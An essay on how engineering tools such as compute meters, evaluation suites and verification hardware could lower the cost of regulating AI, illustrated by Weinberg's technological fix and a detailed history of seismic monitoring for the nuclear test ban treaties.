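# Technical fixes that lower the cost of AI regulation

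## What a safety rule costs and how engineering can change it

Many safety rules fail even though most of the people involved agree that the danger is real. They fail because they cost too much to obey, because inspectors cannot tell who is breaking them, or because they would force companies and governments to reveal things they would rather keep secret. Supporters of such a rule can bargain harder, or they can try to reduce these obstacles without changing the rule, by building an instrument, a substitute material or a piece of software. People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence have been urging engineers to try this since at least 2022. The idea is much older than AI, and seismologists, chemical manufacturers and cigarette companies have all been involved in earlier attempts, with very different results.

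The policy cost of a rule is everything that counts against adopting it. A technical fix is a device, method or piece of software that lowers some part of that cost. A fix does not necessarily increase a rule's stringency, which is how much the rule requires of the people it binds. Once a cheap fix exists, a legislature may pass a stronger rule than it could have passed before. It may instead decide that no rule is necessary, or pass a weak one and cite the fix as its reason.

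### Five kinds of cost

Compliance cost is what a regulated party spends or gives up to obey a rule. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk to evaluate those models, test them against deliberate attack and report serious incidents. Good evaluation is slow, and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, often spends person-months on one suite of tests, according to the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt in *Building Technology to Drive AI Governance*. People must attempt the same tasks to provide a baseline, the model must run through them many times, and somebody must review the results by hand to work out why it succeeded or failed.

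Enforcement cost is the cost of finding out whether people are obeying a rule and acting when they are not. Under the same Act, a company must notify the European Commission once the computation used to train a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ operations. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) surveyed AI policy documents from the EU, the US and China. They observed that companies can fulfil such reporting duties but governments will struggle to enforce them, because no method then existed for verifying whether somebody was training a large model. One remedy under discussion was chips that count or cap the computations they perform.

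Complying with a rule can also mean giving up some secrecy or, in agreements between states, some sovereignty. An inspector who wants to check how a company built its model may ask for the weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model), the training data and the logs of the model's use. Companies are reluctant to give outsiders access to any of these. Governments that inspect one another also worry about exposing military secrets.

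Safety rules can also affect people they were not meant to cover. Reuel, Soder and colleagues warn that badly designed registration schemes, disclosure duties or pre-market approvals could burden AI research and raise barriers to entry, which would favour the large companies already in the market.

Political opposition, the last of the five, partly reflects the other four, since people who expect to bear those costs will organise against the rule. It also depends on how many people the rule affects. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), an online post addressed to engineers, says that a rule covering only training runs above a certain size seems much easier politically than one covering every use of computing power. To enforce the narrower rule, a regulator has to be able to tell large runs from small ones, and the post suggests that devices on the network switches of data centres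 could do this. By making the narrower rule enforceable, such devices would reduce the number of opponents even if they saved nobody money.

A single device can lower some of these costs and raise others. A meter on a chip makes enforcement cheaper, but it also raises the chip's price and adds to its owner's fear of being watched. This is why the post's list of desirable features for such hardware is demanding: it should be secure, protect privacy, cost little, resist tampering and show when someone has tampered with it. The post concedes that tamper-proof hardware may not be achievable, and that hardware which is prohibitively expensive to tamper with at scale might be good enough.

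### The case for building the tools first

Technically skilled people who think AI governance matters often ask Steinhardt what they should do. In an essay that was online by February 2026, he recommends building technology that changes the information and incentives everybody else works with. He argues that safety work inside a company remains subject to its leadership's priorities, which commercial pressure and competition largely dictate, and that moving into politics means giving up their main advantage to compete with experienced operators. He names two mechanisms by which technology has changed information and incentives in other fields.

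Better measurement is one way engineering can change what a safety rule costs. Regulators could set fuel-economy standards for American cars once they had the chassis dynamometer, a machine that simulates road resistance and gives the same reading each time for the same car. Continuous monitoring of industrial carbon dioxide similarly supported emissions trading, and genetic sequencing of bacteria in food let investigators trace an outbreak to its source and recall the right product. In each case, the regulator and the regulated could both reproduce the number, and a legislature can write such a number into law and penalise whoever misses it. AI mostly lacks numbers this reliable. The EU's Act calls for evaluation with standardised, state-of-the-art tools, and California's SB 53 creates similar expectations, but without reproducible test suites, developers largely decide how to measure their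 own systems.

The other mechanism is falling cost. Wind and solar power became cheaper as production grew, a pattern that engineers call Wright's law, until clean energy could compete on price. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how this could change climate diplomacy. Negotiators traditionally bargain over how to share the burden of cutting emissions, but that burden disappears if clean technology costs less than dirty fuel. For pasteurised milk, subsidised depots first showed that a market existed, and commercial investment then brought the price down. Mandatory pasteurisation has since greatly reduced typhoid outbreaks. For AI, Steinhardt hopes for cheap evaluation of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and for tools that let an auditor examine a model without taking its secrets.

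The essay has some weaknesses as evidence. Its historical cases are all successes, and Steinhardt does not look for cheap technologies that left a rule unchanged or helped to prevent one. The market largely drove the adoption of wind and solar, so that case shows good practice spreading but is weaker evidence about whether a rule became possible. Steinhardt also has a stake in the answer, since he describes tools that his organisation, Transluce, is building.

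Measures of AI progress can also become unreliable as models improve. The essay's preferred measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete on its own, and it gives a doubling time of roughly seven months since 2019. METR's "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and its "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models" (May 2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with METR's current tasks. A law that relied on this measure would have needed a new one just as the models became more capable. A commenter on the essay also argued that a language model's explanation of its answer is only more generated text, so better measurement of outputs could create an appearance of accountability with little substance.

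*AI Governance Needs Technical Work* argues that an agreement or regulation works only if regulators can catch violators and penalise or stop them quickly, consistently and harshly enough to prevent serious breaches. The people who decide on the rule must also find the enforcement method acceptable, which is more likely if it does not expose many commercial, military or personal secrets and is not extremely expensive. The post draws what it calls a limited analogy to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors rely on a wide range of equipment to verify that countries comply with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

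The two arguments require rather different engineering. Steinhardt mostly has in mind tools that developers would gladly use once they were cheap, and these can succeed if most people use them honestly. The 2022 post has to account for adversaries, and even proposes equipment that would find hidden data centres by their heat and electromagnetic emissions. Tools for verification, which means checking by means the other side cannot easily falsify, have to work even when people try to defeat them.

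Both kinds of work are part of technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. The paper distinguishes this from research that makes AI systems safer, and describes three ways it can help. It can identify where governments need to step in, as when researchers track progress in video generation and so anticipate deepfakes. It can inform a choice between policies, for example through better models of how a harm would come about. And it can enhance governments' options by providing ways to enforce or comply with a requirement. Steinhardt's gauges of AI progress mostly serve the first two purposes, and technical fixes serve the third.

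The same paper warns against techno-solutionism, or relying solely on technical fixes for complex problems that often involve values. The dangers it lists include a lack of democratic oversight and new problems that the fixes create. It does not claim that the tools it catalogues can be built, and it calls many of them hypothetical. It also notes that some of them conflict, since broad outside access to AI systems, for instance, can undermine their security. Other governance problems, such as how to give the countries that AI affects a proper part in international decisions, may have mainly non-technical answers. Still, the paper predicts that progress on the technical problems will make governance more robust on balance, which seems a fair view of what the strategy can achieve.

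### An older argument about technological fixes

Much the same argument took place in the 1960s. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965, according to *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (Johnston, 2018). He gave the idea its classic defence in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966). He reasoned that a social problem exists because many people behave in a way that society finds unacceptable, so solving it requires persuading a great many of them to change, while a technological problem involves far fewer decisions. He therefore looked for inventions that would either eliminate a social problem without changing anybody's attitudes or alter it enough "to make its resolution more feasible".

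His examples range from sensible to alarming. An intra-uterine device requires a woman to decide once, while the contraceptive pill depends on her motivation every day. Safer cars would reduce traffic deaths faster than a campaign to teach people to drive carefully, a point he took from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Engineers could use nuclear power to desalt seawater instead of persuading Californians to use less water. He suggested that the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a quick fix for war.

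Most of these inventions are alternatives to a rule. With enough desalted water, for example, nobody has to ration it. The technical fixes that AI governance researchers propose would usually accompany a rule and make it bearable, which puts them under the more modest half of Weinberg's definition. They still have the weaknesses he admitted. He wrote that technological solutions tend to be incomplete and "metastable", meaning that they hold for a while and then fail, and that they tend to replace one social problem with another. His critics said that putting a fix into effect takes social action in any case. He agreed that technology would never replace social engineering, but thought it could offer broader options and buy time. His forecasts deserve some caution. He had little doubt that huge nuclear desalting plants would be built on many dry coasts within ten to twenty years, which did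 not happen, and he was urging the government to put laboratories like his own to work on social problems.

A political objection to solving problems this way is that it puts experts in charge. In Weinberg's scheme, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2018) describes it, the government would assign teams of engineers to take responsibility for social problems. The public might assess their plans or vote on them, but that is hard to reconcile with a scheme that relies on engineers' special competence.

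Weinberg also noticed that a neat solution draws attention to the problem it solves. He doubted that Americans would have worried as much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been available to end it. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon built a theory around this sort of matching between solutions and problems. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes the theory's three streams, which run through a political system more or less independently: problems that people want the government to address, proposals that experts develop, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and public mood. A new policy gets its chance when the three meet in a brief "policy window", which a crisis may open. Before that, specialists spend years circulating, softening and revising proposals, and those that survive tend to be technically workable. Later researchers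 derived testable propositions from the theory: a proposal has a better chance if it has been shown to be technically feasible, fits prevailing values, has an acceptable cost to the budget and faces little organised opposition.

Kingdon's account is a reason to start the strategy early. Steinhardt ends with the same point, that AI will cause disruption, the disruption will open a window, and the technical foundations may or may not be ready. But feasibility is only one of several conditions. Signé cites research in which accidents and crises do not automatically open a window. Other work Signé cites separates getting a proposal onto the agenda from getting it adopted, where veto powers and party numbers matter. The technology may also come from an interested party. According to one account Signé cites, large technology companies now both promote their own platforms as essential solutions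 to policy problems and lobby for them.

ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* recounts three rules for identifying problems that suit a technological fix, which Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science and society, and the economist Richard Nelson offered in *Nature* in December 2008. The technology must largely embody the cause-and-effect link between the problem and its solution. People must be able to judge its effects by fairly unambiguous criteria. Research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardised technical core that already exists. Vaccines meet all of these conditions, so they work reliably even in a badly run health system, and opposition has not stopped their long-term advance. No method of teaching reading, which meets none of the conditions, has won lasting dominance, and Sarewitz and Nelson saw no compelling evidence of improvement even over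 a century. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) proposed using the rules as a formal procedure for screening technologies within a wider policy-making process.

Current AI tools meet this test unevenly. The number of computations in a training run is an almost perfectly unambiguous criterion, but it is only a proxy for danger, so the causal link is weak. Fairness measures do worse. The EU's AI Act requires developers to mitigate possible biases in their data, but Reuel, Soder and colleagues point out that there is no universally accepted framework for deciding what fairness means technically. They also found that many safety evaluations did not yet exist in 2024, and that those that did might not capture what they were meant to measure. On that evidence, much of AI evaluation looks closer to teaching reading than to vaccination, and a regulator should expect cheaper tests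 to help less than cheaper vaccines did.

### What a cheaper fix does to the best rule

Even a fix that works can leave a regulator and an industry wanting different things, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a rule can demand any amount q of risk reduction, from 0 to 100 units. The first units do the most good, so the benefit to the public of one more unit is 100 − q. The first units are also the easiest to deliver, so the cost to industry of one more unit is c·q, where c reflects how expensive the available technology is. A regulator who weighs the two will tighten the rule until the next unit costs exactly what it is worth:

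100 − q = c·q, which gives q = 100 / (1 + c).

With c at 3, the best level is 25. If an engineer finds a method that lowers c to 1, the best level rises to 50. Industry's total cost is the area under its marginal-cost line, c·q²/2. Before the invention, that is 3 × 25² / 2, or 937.5. Afterwards, it is 1,250 if the regulator raises the rule to 50 and 312.5 if the rule stays at 25. The public's total benefit is 100q − q²/2.

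| | c | Level required (q) | Cost to industry | Benefit to public | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 3 | 25 | 937.5 | 2,187.5 | 1,250 |
| After the fix, same rule | 1 | 25 | 312.5 | 2,187.5 | 1,875 |
| After the fix, tighter rule | 1 | 50 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 2,500 |
| Much cheaper fix, tighter rule | 1/3 | 75 | 937.5 | 4,687.5 | 3,750 |

The tighter rule doubles the net gain to society, from 1,250 to 2,500, but leaves industry 312.5 worse off than if nobody had invented anything. A firm that discovers the method and expects the regulator to respond therefore has a reason to hide it. The firm would do best to use the method secretly while the regulator still believed that c was 3. Suppose instead that it must either shelve the invention or publish it. If p is the chance that publication leads to the tighter rule, publishing costs the firm 312.5 + 937.5p on average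 and shelving costs it 937.5, so publishing is better only when p is below two-thirds. A firm that feels sure the rule will not change will gladly promote the fix. It may even forestall a stricter rule by adopting the fix voluntarily, so that the pressure for one fades.

A cheap enough fix eases this conflict of interest. If c falls to one-third, the regulator will want a level of 75, and industry will pay 937.5, the same as it paid at the start. If c falls further, industry will pay less than it did at the start, even under the tighter rule. With these curves, firms lose most from a fix that is only moderately cheap.

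The model leaves out a lot. It treats the industry as one firm, but if only one company owns the cheap method, that company may welcome a strict rule because its rivals would have to buy from it. The model also assumes that the regulator knows c and adjusts smoothly, which few regulators do. Finally, it counts only compliance cost. When a fix makes enforcement cheaper, the direct saving goes to the regulator, and costs rise for firms that had been cheating.

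### Cheap tools and bad rules

A lower policy cost makes a rule easier to adopt, whether or not anyone should adopt it. The line 100 − q represents whatever the people in charge value, even if it isn't a real benefit. If they value silencing their critics, then by the same arithmetic, lowering the cost of doing so will lead them to do more of it.

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues give the example of hardware that monitors advanced chips. A government could use it to see which companies are privately developing the largest models, but it could also subject individuals who use such chips for legitimate purposes to unreasonable surveillance. Controlling what AI systems produce raises the same difficulty. Reuel, Soder and colleagues surveyed documents including China's 2021 provisions on recommendation algorithms, which require providers to keep their services oriented towards mainstream values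 and to stop the spread of "negative information". They judged the available techniques for holding a model to a chosen set of values to be imperfect and open to circumvention. An engineer who improved these techniques could help a company stop its model from explaining how to build a weapon, but the same work would make political censorship easier.

Engineers can limit the damage by building devices that reveal less. A device that reports only whether a training run exceeds a very high threshold reveals little to a government about a person with a handful of chips, unlike one that logs every computation. But whoever controls the threshold can lower it later without buying new hardware, so that the device reports smaller runs too.

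## Earthquake science and the nuclear test ban

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear weapon tests. The treaty they signed banned tests only in the air, in space and under water, and underground testing continued for another three decades. One reason the treaty left out underground tests was that many American officials did not believe that seismologists could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (CTBT stands for Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty), conclude that the methods were considerably better than key advisers said at the time.

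The demand for a ban came from fear of fallout. In 1954 radioactive debris from an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Both superpowers were soon willing to discuss a ban, but they disagreed about enforcement. The Americans wanted a control system before they promised anything, because they thought a closed society could test in secret. The Soviets wanted the promise first and said that inspections would help American spies. Enforcement and lost secrecy were therefore among the main drawbacks of a ban. Instruments that could recognise a test from far away might reduce both.

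### The Conference of Experts

President Eisenhower proposed that scientists work out the practicalities before the politicians negotiated. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first replied that technical experts could not solve a political problem, but he gave way, and the Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The delegates soon settled how to detect most tests. An explosion in the air produces sound waves, a radio signal and radioactive debris, and the sound of even a small explosion in the ocean carries for thousands of kilometres. But a bomb buried deeply enough to contain its debris can be detected from a distance only by the seismic waves it sends through the ground. The experts had records of only one such explosion, the Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT).

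The experts accepted only one method for recognising an explosion, which used the direction in which the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the first wave should lift the ground at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, so the first wave should lift the ground at some stations and lower it at others. The Western experts wanted a clear reading at five or more stations for each event, and this requirement largely determined how many stations the world would need.

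Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110, plus existing earthquake observatories. Western delegates objected that anyone running an observatory could swap a few wires and make an explosion look like an earthquake. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested aiming to identify events of five kilotons or more instead of one, and the conference recommended a network based on his plan: 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships. Each post would have about ten seismographs and 30 specialists. Even so, 20 to 100 events a year of five kilotons or more would remain unexplained, and somebody would have to visit the sites of these events.

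Scoville's account of the conference, *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* (released by the CIA in 1993), reports that many in the American delegation had arrived believing the Soviets wanted a system they could cheat. The talks changed the minds of all the Western representatives with whom the subject came up. The Soviets had pressed for a network sensitive enough to catch one-kiloton tests, which a government planning to cheat would have been unlikely to do. They also accepted 15 to 20 control posts on their own territory, foreign observers on flights to collect debris, and the principle of on-site inspection. But the two sides did not settle who would decide when to inspect. The West wanted an inspection after every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to vote on each case, with every member holding a veto.

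### Signals, magnitudes and false alarms

A monitor first has to detect signals and work out which ones at different stations came from the same event. This is hard because about ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to those from the Rainier test. The arrival times at several stations then give the location and, less reliably, the depth. Location and depth are enough to rule out a bomb for most events, since nobody can bury one 30 kilometres down. Richards and Zavales cite work by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and others showing that 90 per cent of events of magnitude 4.5 or above can be identified as earthquakes by their depth or by a position well out to sea.

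For the rest, the direction of first motion proved unreliable. The first waves often emerge gradually from background noise, so it is impossible to be sure whether the trace went up or down. The method that succeeded compares two measurements of the same event. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures waves that travel deep inside the Earth, and surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures slower waves that spread over its surface. Explosions generate weaker surface waves than earthquakes with the same mb. One underground explosion in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of only 3.9, while an earthquake with the same mb would have had about 6.1. Among events in Nevada, the average gap was 0.8 units. Because magnitude scales are logarithmic, this means that earthquakes there produced surface waves 10^0.8, or about six, times as large.

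Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield from its magnitude with a formula fitted to tests of known size. For typical explosions in one kind of rock at the Nevada Test Site, a relation published in 1981 is

m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. If stations record a magnitude of 4.75, then log Y = (4.75 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 1.02, and the yield is about 10.6 kilotons. But the answer depends on the rock at the site and along the path of the waves. For Balapan, in the main Soviet testing area in Kazakhstan, a relation published in 1992 gives only 2.5 kilotons for the same magnitude. American experts in 1960, working from very few explosions, would have said 19.

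| Relation | Yield at magnitude 4.75 | Yield at magnitude 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| US experts, 1960: m = 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | 19 kt | 0.6 kt |
| Nevada, 1981: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 10.6 kt | 0.6 kt |
| Balapan, 1992: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 2.5 kt | 0.1 kt |

The last column is rough, because a line fitted to larger explosions may not hold for small ones. Still, it shows why a government would want a lower detection threshold. With the Nevada formula, lowering the threshold by one unit of magnitude reduces the size of the largest test that could go undetected by a factor of about 17.

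Lowering the magnitude threshold produces more false alarms. Earthquakes follow the relation log N = a − bM, described by Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter, where N is the yearly number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, a depends on the region and b is usually close to 1. Lowering M by one unit therefore multiplies N by about ten. American officials estimated in 1962 that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 and 170 above 4.0, which implies a factor of seven per unit. The earlier estimates, 100 and 600, imply a factor of eleven. At a factor of ten, lowering the threshold from 4.75 to 3.75 would mean ruling out 400 Soviet earthquakes a year instead of 40. If a quarter of them remained unexplained, the number of sites to visit would rise from 10 to 100. The true increase would probably be larger, because weaker signals are harder to interpret.

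### The estimates come apart

In October 1958 the United States set off more underground explosions in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. The following January an American diplomat told his Soviet counterpart that, given the new records, the Geneva estimates looked far too optimistic. Ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes as estimated seemed to match an explosion of a given size, and the recommended network would reach its 90 per cent success rate only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, testified to Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions, but by the early 1970s it was apparent that the real number was about zero.

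The two sides' scientists met at the end of 1959 to go through the data. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, they disagreed about the instruments, the statistics and even the definition of magnitude. The Soviets left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion, where the structure of the Earth weakens the waves, while the Americans insisted on using every reading. The Americans derived M = 3.65 + log Y, and the Soviets derived M = 4.2 + 0.67 log Y from the same explosions.

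For one kiloton the logarithm is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. By the rule of ten, this gap of 0.55 should change the number of competing earthquakes by a factor of about 3.5. The Americans estimated 25,000 such earthquakes a year worldwide and the Soviets initially estimated 7,400, a ratio of 3.4. The Soviets later reduced their figure to 3,000. Barth reports that every scientist ended up on his own government's side, but Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments or that the Americans had instructions to disagree.

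The idea of a muffled explosion was even more damaging. At the suggestion of Edward Teller, a weapons physicist who opposed a ban, scientists at the RAND Corporation had studied the effect of setting off a bomb inside a very large underground cavity. If the cavity was big enough, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. According to this theory, a bomb twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb could go undetected by the network. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a ban, presented the theory to the Soviets alongside one of its inventors. He later recalled that the Soviets seemed stunned that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale.

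An American review panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield was more likely. Small chemical explosions supported the principle but suggested a factor below 300. It was also unclear whether anyone could build such a cavity, let alone secretly. In 1962, an American project planned to build one for an explosion of just 100 tons, in a year and for $3.2 million. By 1965, the project had spent more than that and had not started building the cavity.

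### Vela Uniform and the number of inspections

The same review panel, led by the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner, recommended a large research programme. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency ran it as Project Vela, whose seismic branch was Vela Uniform. National support for American seismology had been about $0.7 million a year, and the government increased it more than thirtyfold. Some of the money paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations with standard instruments. The network's earthquake records also supported the theory of plate tectonics.

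The early results were mixed. Placing seismometers in deep boreholes made signals five to ten times clearer against the background noise. In December 1961 a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexican salt, code-named Gnome, produced stronger signals than a five-kiloton one in Nevada, and stations in Japan and Sweden picked it up. But seismologists estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres. Under the inspection rules the Soviets were proposing, Gnome would have counted as an earthquake.

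In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty based on what seismologists could do. It would have banned tests in the air and under water, and underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The United States also asked to inspect about 30 per cent of unexplained events, or about twenty a year in the Soviet Union. Within six weeks the Soviets accepted the threshold, provided that everyone also suspended smaller tests, but they offered no inspection quota. Neither side knew that the limit would have constrained the Soviets more tightly. Magnitude 4.75 later proved to correspond to an explosion of 2.5 kilotons at their main test site and about 10 kilotons in Nevada.

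The two governments then bargained over the number of inspections a year. In 1961 the Americans asked for twenty and the Soviets offered three. By the summer of 1962, better earthquake counts from Vela had reduced the estimate of unexplained Soviet events above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15 a year, and the Americans lowered their demand. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, President Kennedy asked for eight to ten, and Khrushchev would allow two or three. They also discussed putting sealed automatic seismic stations on each other's territory. The Americans thought seven might be enough, and the Soviets would accept three.

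A rough calculation shows how much difference it makes to have eight inspections a year instead of three. Suppose that twelve events a year remain unexplained and that one of them is a secret test. Three inspections chosen at random have a 3/12, or 25 per cent, chance of including it, and eight have a 67 per cent chance. A state that needed one test a year for five years would have to escape every time. The chance that inspectors visit at least one test site in that period is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76 per cent, with three inspections a year and over 99 per cent with eight. If a visit to the right place yields proof only half the time, the chance of proving at least one violation is 49 per cent with three inspections a year and 87 per cent with eight. Allowing for such failures is reasonable because Scoville warned that proving a violation might require drilling many hundreds of feet for a radioactive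 sample.

Seismology can provide the figure of twelve in this calculation, but it cannot determine whether a 49 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter a government, or how much harm five small tests would do. Richards and Zavales see this as a recurring problem in the test-ban debates, in which technical experts had to decide whether a capability was acceptable, which is ultimately a political question.

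### Why the 1963 treaty stopped at the surface

In March 1963 Romney told Congress that the proposed system would detect most tests down to 1 kiloton in granite and 2 to 6 kilotons in tuff, a softer volcanic rock, but only those above 20 kilotons in loose sediment. He added that muffling could weaken signals by a factor of 200. Richards and Zavales judge that a comprehensive treaty probably could not have won the two-thirds Senate majority it needed, even if the two leaders had agreed on a number of inspections. On 2 July Khrushchev offered to ban tests everywhere except underground, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text by 25 July. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call the resulting treaty the first major formal arms control agreement between the two sides in the Cold War.

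The treaty contained no control posts, inspectors or quotas. Each government would rely on instruments outside the other's territory, which detected explosions in the air and the oceans well. A ban on underground tests still seemed to require people on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would not admit enough of them to satisfy Washington. In that sense, the available detectors determined what governments could ban.

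Problems with detection do not fully explain why the treaty allowed underground tests. The treaty banned tests in outer space even though a 1962 panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, had concluded that they would be difficult to detect, so governments could evidently tolerate imperfect verification in some places. The American military also wanted to continue testing underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory made their support for the treaty conditional on an extensive underground programme. Perfect seismographs would not have removed their objection to an underground ban and might have made it more urgent, since a state can't secretly violate a ban that everyone can verify.

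The Senate approved the partial ban by 80 votes to 19. The ban greatly reduced fallout, the original reason for wanting one, but it did little to slow the development of weapons. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. By removing the most visible harm of testing, the treaty probably made the remaining tests easier for the public to ignore.

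### What seismologists could do a few years later

Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the level the United States had wanted in 1963. Comparing surface and body waves had replaced first motion as the way to tell explosions from earthquakes, and the new worldwide network's records were good enough to use this method routinely down to magnitude 4.5, below the 4.75 threshold of the earlier proposals. When Sykes and his colleagues tested the method at that level, it identified all the events that depth and location had left unexplained. The Geneva network was never built, but it would apparently have reached magnitude 3, roughly a tenfold improvement on the capability negotiators had asked for.

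This finding needs some qualification. The worldwide network would still have needed more stations in and around the Soviet Union. A threshold of 4.75 also leaves room for small tests, and for larger ones if muffling works, though muffling now looks much less practical than it did in 1963. Defence agencies had funded Richards's research for three decades, so he knew the subject well but also had an interest in its reputation. Seismologists also learned a good deal from recording the underground tests that a full ban would have prevented, so a government that waited for this evidence before signing would have needed the other side to keep testing.

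In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. By the Nevada formula, that corresponds to magnitude 5.7, almost a full unit above the threshold both had been prepared to accept in 1960. Seismologists could have policed a much stricter limit, which suggests that detection was no longer the main obstacle.

### The comprehensive treaty

Scientists continued preparing to monitor a test ban although there was no treaty yet. Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, two researchers at a Swedish defence institute, had concluded that occasional meetings of experts would not produce results, and in 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a permanent Group of Scientific Experts. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how its members spent twenty years designing and testing a global network. In the 1970s they exchanged lists of arrival times by telex.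 In worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991 they sent data to experimental centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area. A third trial, with a prototype data centre in Virginia, began in January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty.

As a result, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 came with a monitoring system that experts were already running in prototype. The system has 170 seismic stations, about the number the Geneva experts had recommended. Fifty of them report continuously, and they can detect and locate events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. Other networks detect sound in the air and oceans, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections.

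The treaty has done less well politically. The Geneva conference required consensus and failed to reach it, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September 1996 (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against; approval needed 67. Better seismographs could address opponents' concern that very small or muffled tests might escape detection, but not their argument that the United States might one day have to test again to be sure its weapons worked.

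By September 2026 the treaty had 179 parties but was still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine countries whose ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, over 90 per cent of the monitoring system's 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready, according to Chernenko's interview with the head of the treaty organisation, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»*. Russia finished the last of its 32 facilities shortly after revoking its ratification and still sends the data to Vienna. But nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty takes effect. In November 2026 about 250 experts gathered in the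 Namibian desert to rehearse one, as Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports.

Countries conducted more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and have conducted fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea. That restraint is now under strain. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and said he had ordered American tests "on an equal basis", according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). His energy secretary later said this would not involve underground nuclear tests, according to Mail.ru's *В ООН предрекли опасную «спираль» при возобновлении ядерных испытаний*. Russia says it will test only if the United States does so first. The treaty provides for on-site inspections to investigate accusations like Trump's, but they are unavailable because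 several countries' ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, Russia and China.

### How much verification is enough

One lesson people draw from arms control is that verification research has to start before diplomats need it. Toivanen's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* bases this case on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first treaty to put American and Soviet inspectors on each other's soil (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). Toivanen found that the verification methods existed before anyone raised the subject in the talks, so they were available once politics shifted, though the technical preparation made little difference until then.

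The test ban largely supports this. In 1958 the experts designed a global system using data from a single underground explosion, and the next few explosions showed that their estimates were wrong while negotiations were under way. In the 1990s the diplomats had a tested network to include in the treaty. Even with this preparation, the treaty has not entered into force, and the INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 despite its inspections. Toivanen's study also covers only one success and comes from Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory that itself develops verification technology. The study shows that preparation can help when a political opening comes, as people now working on ways to verify AI agreements hope, but it cannot show how often no opening comes.

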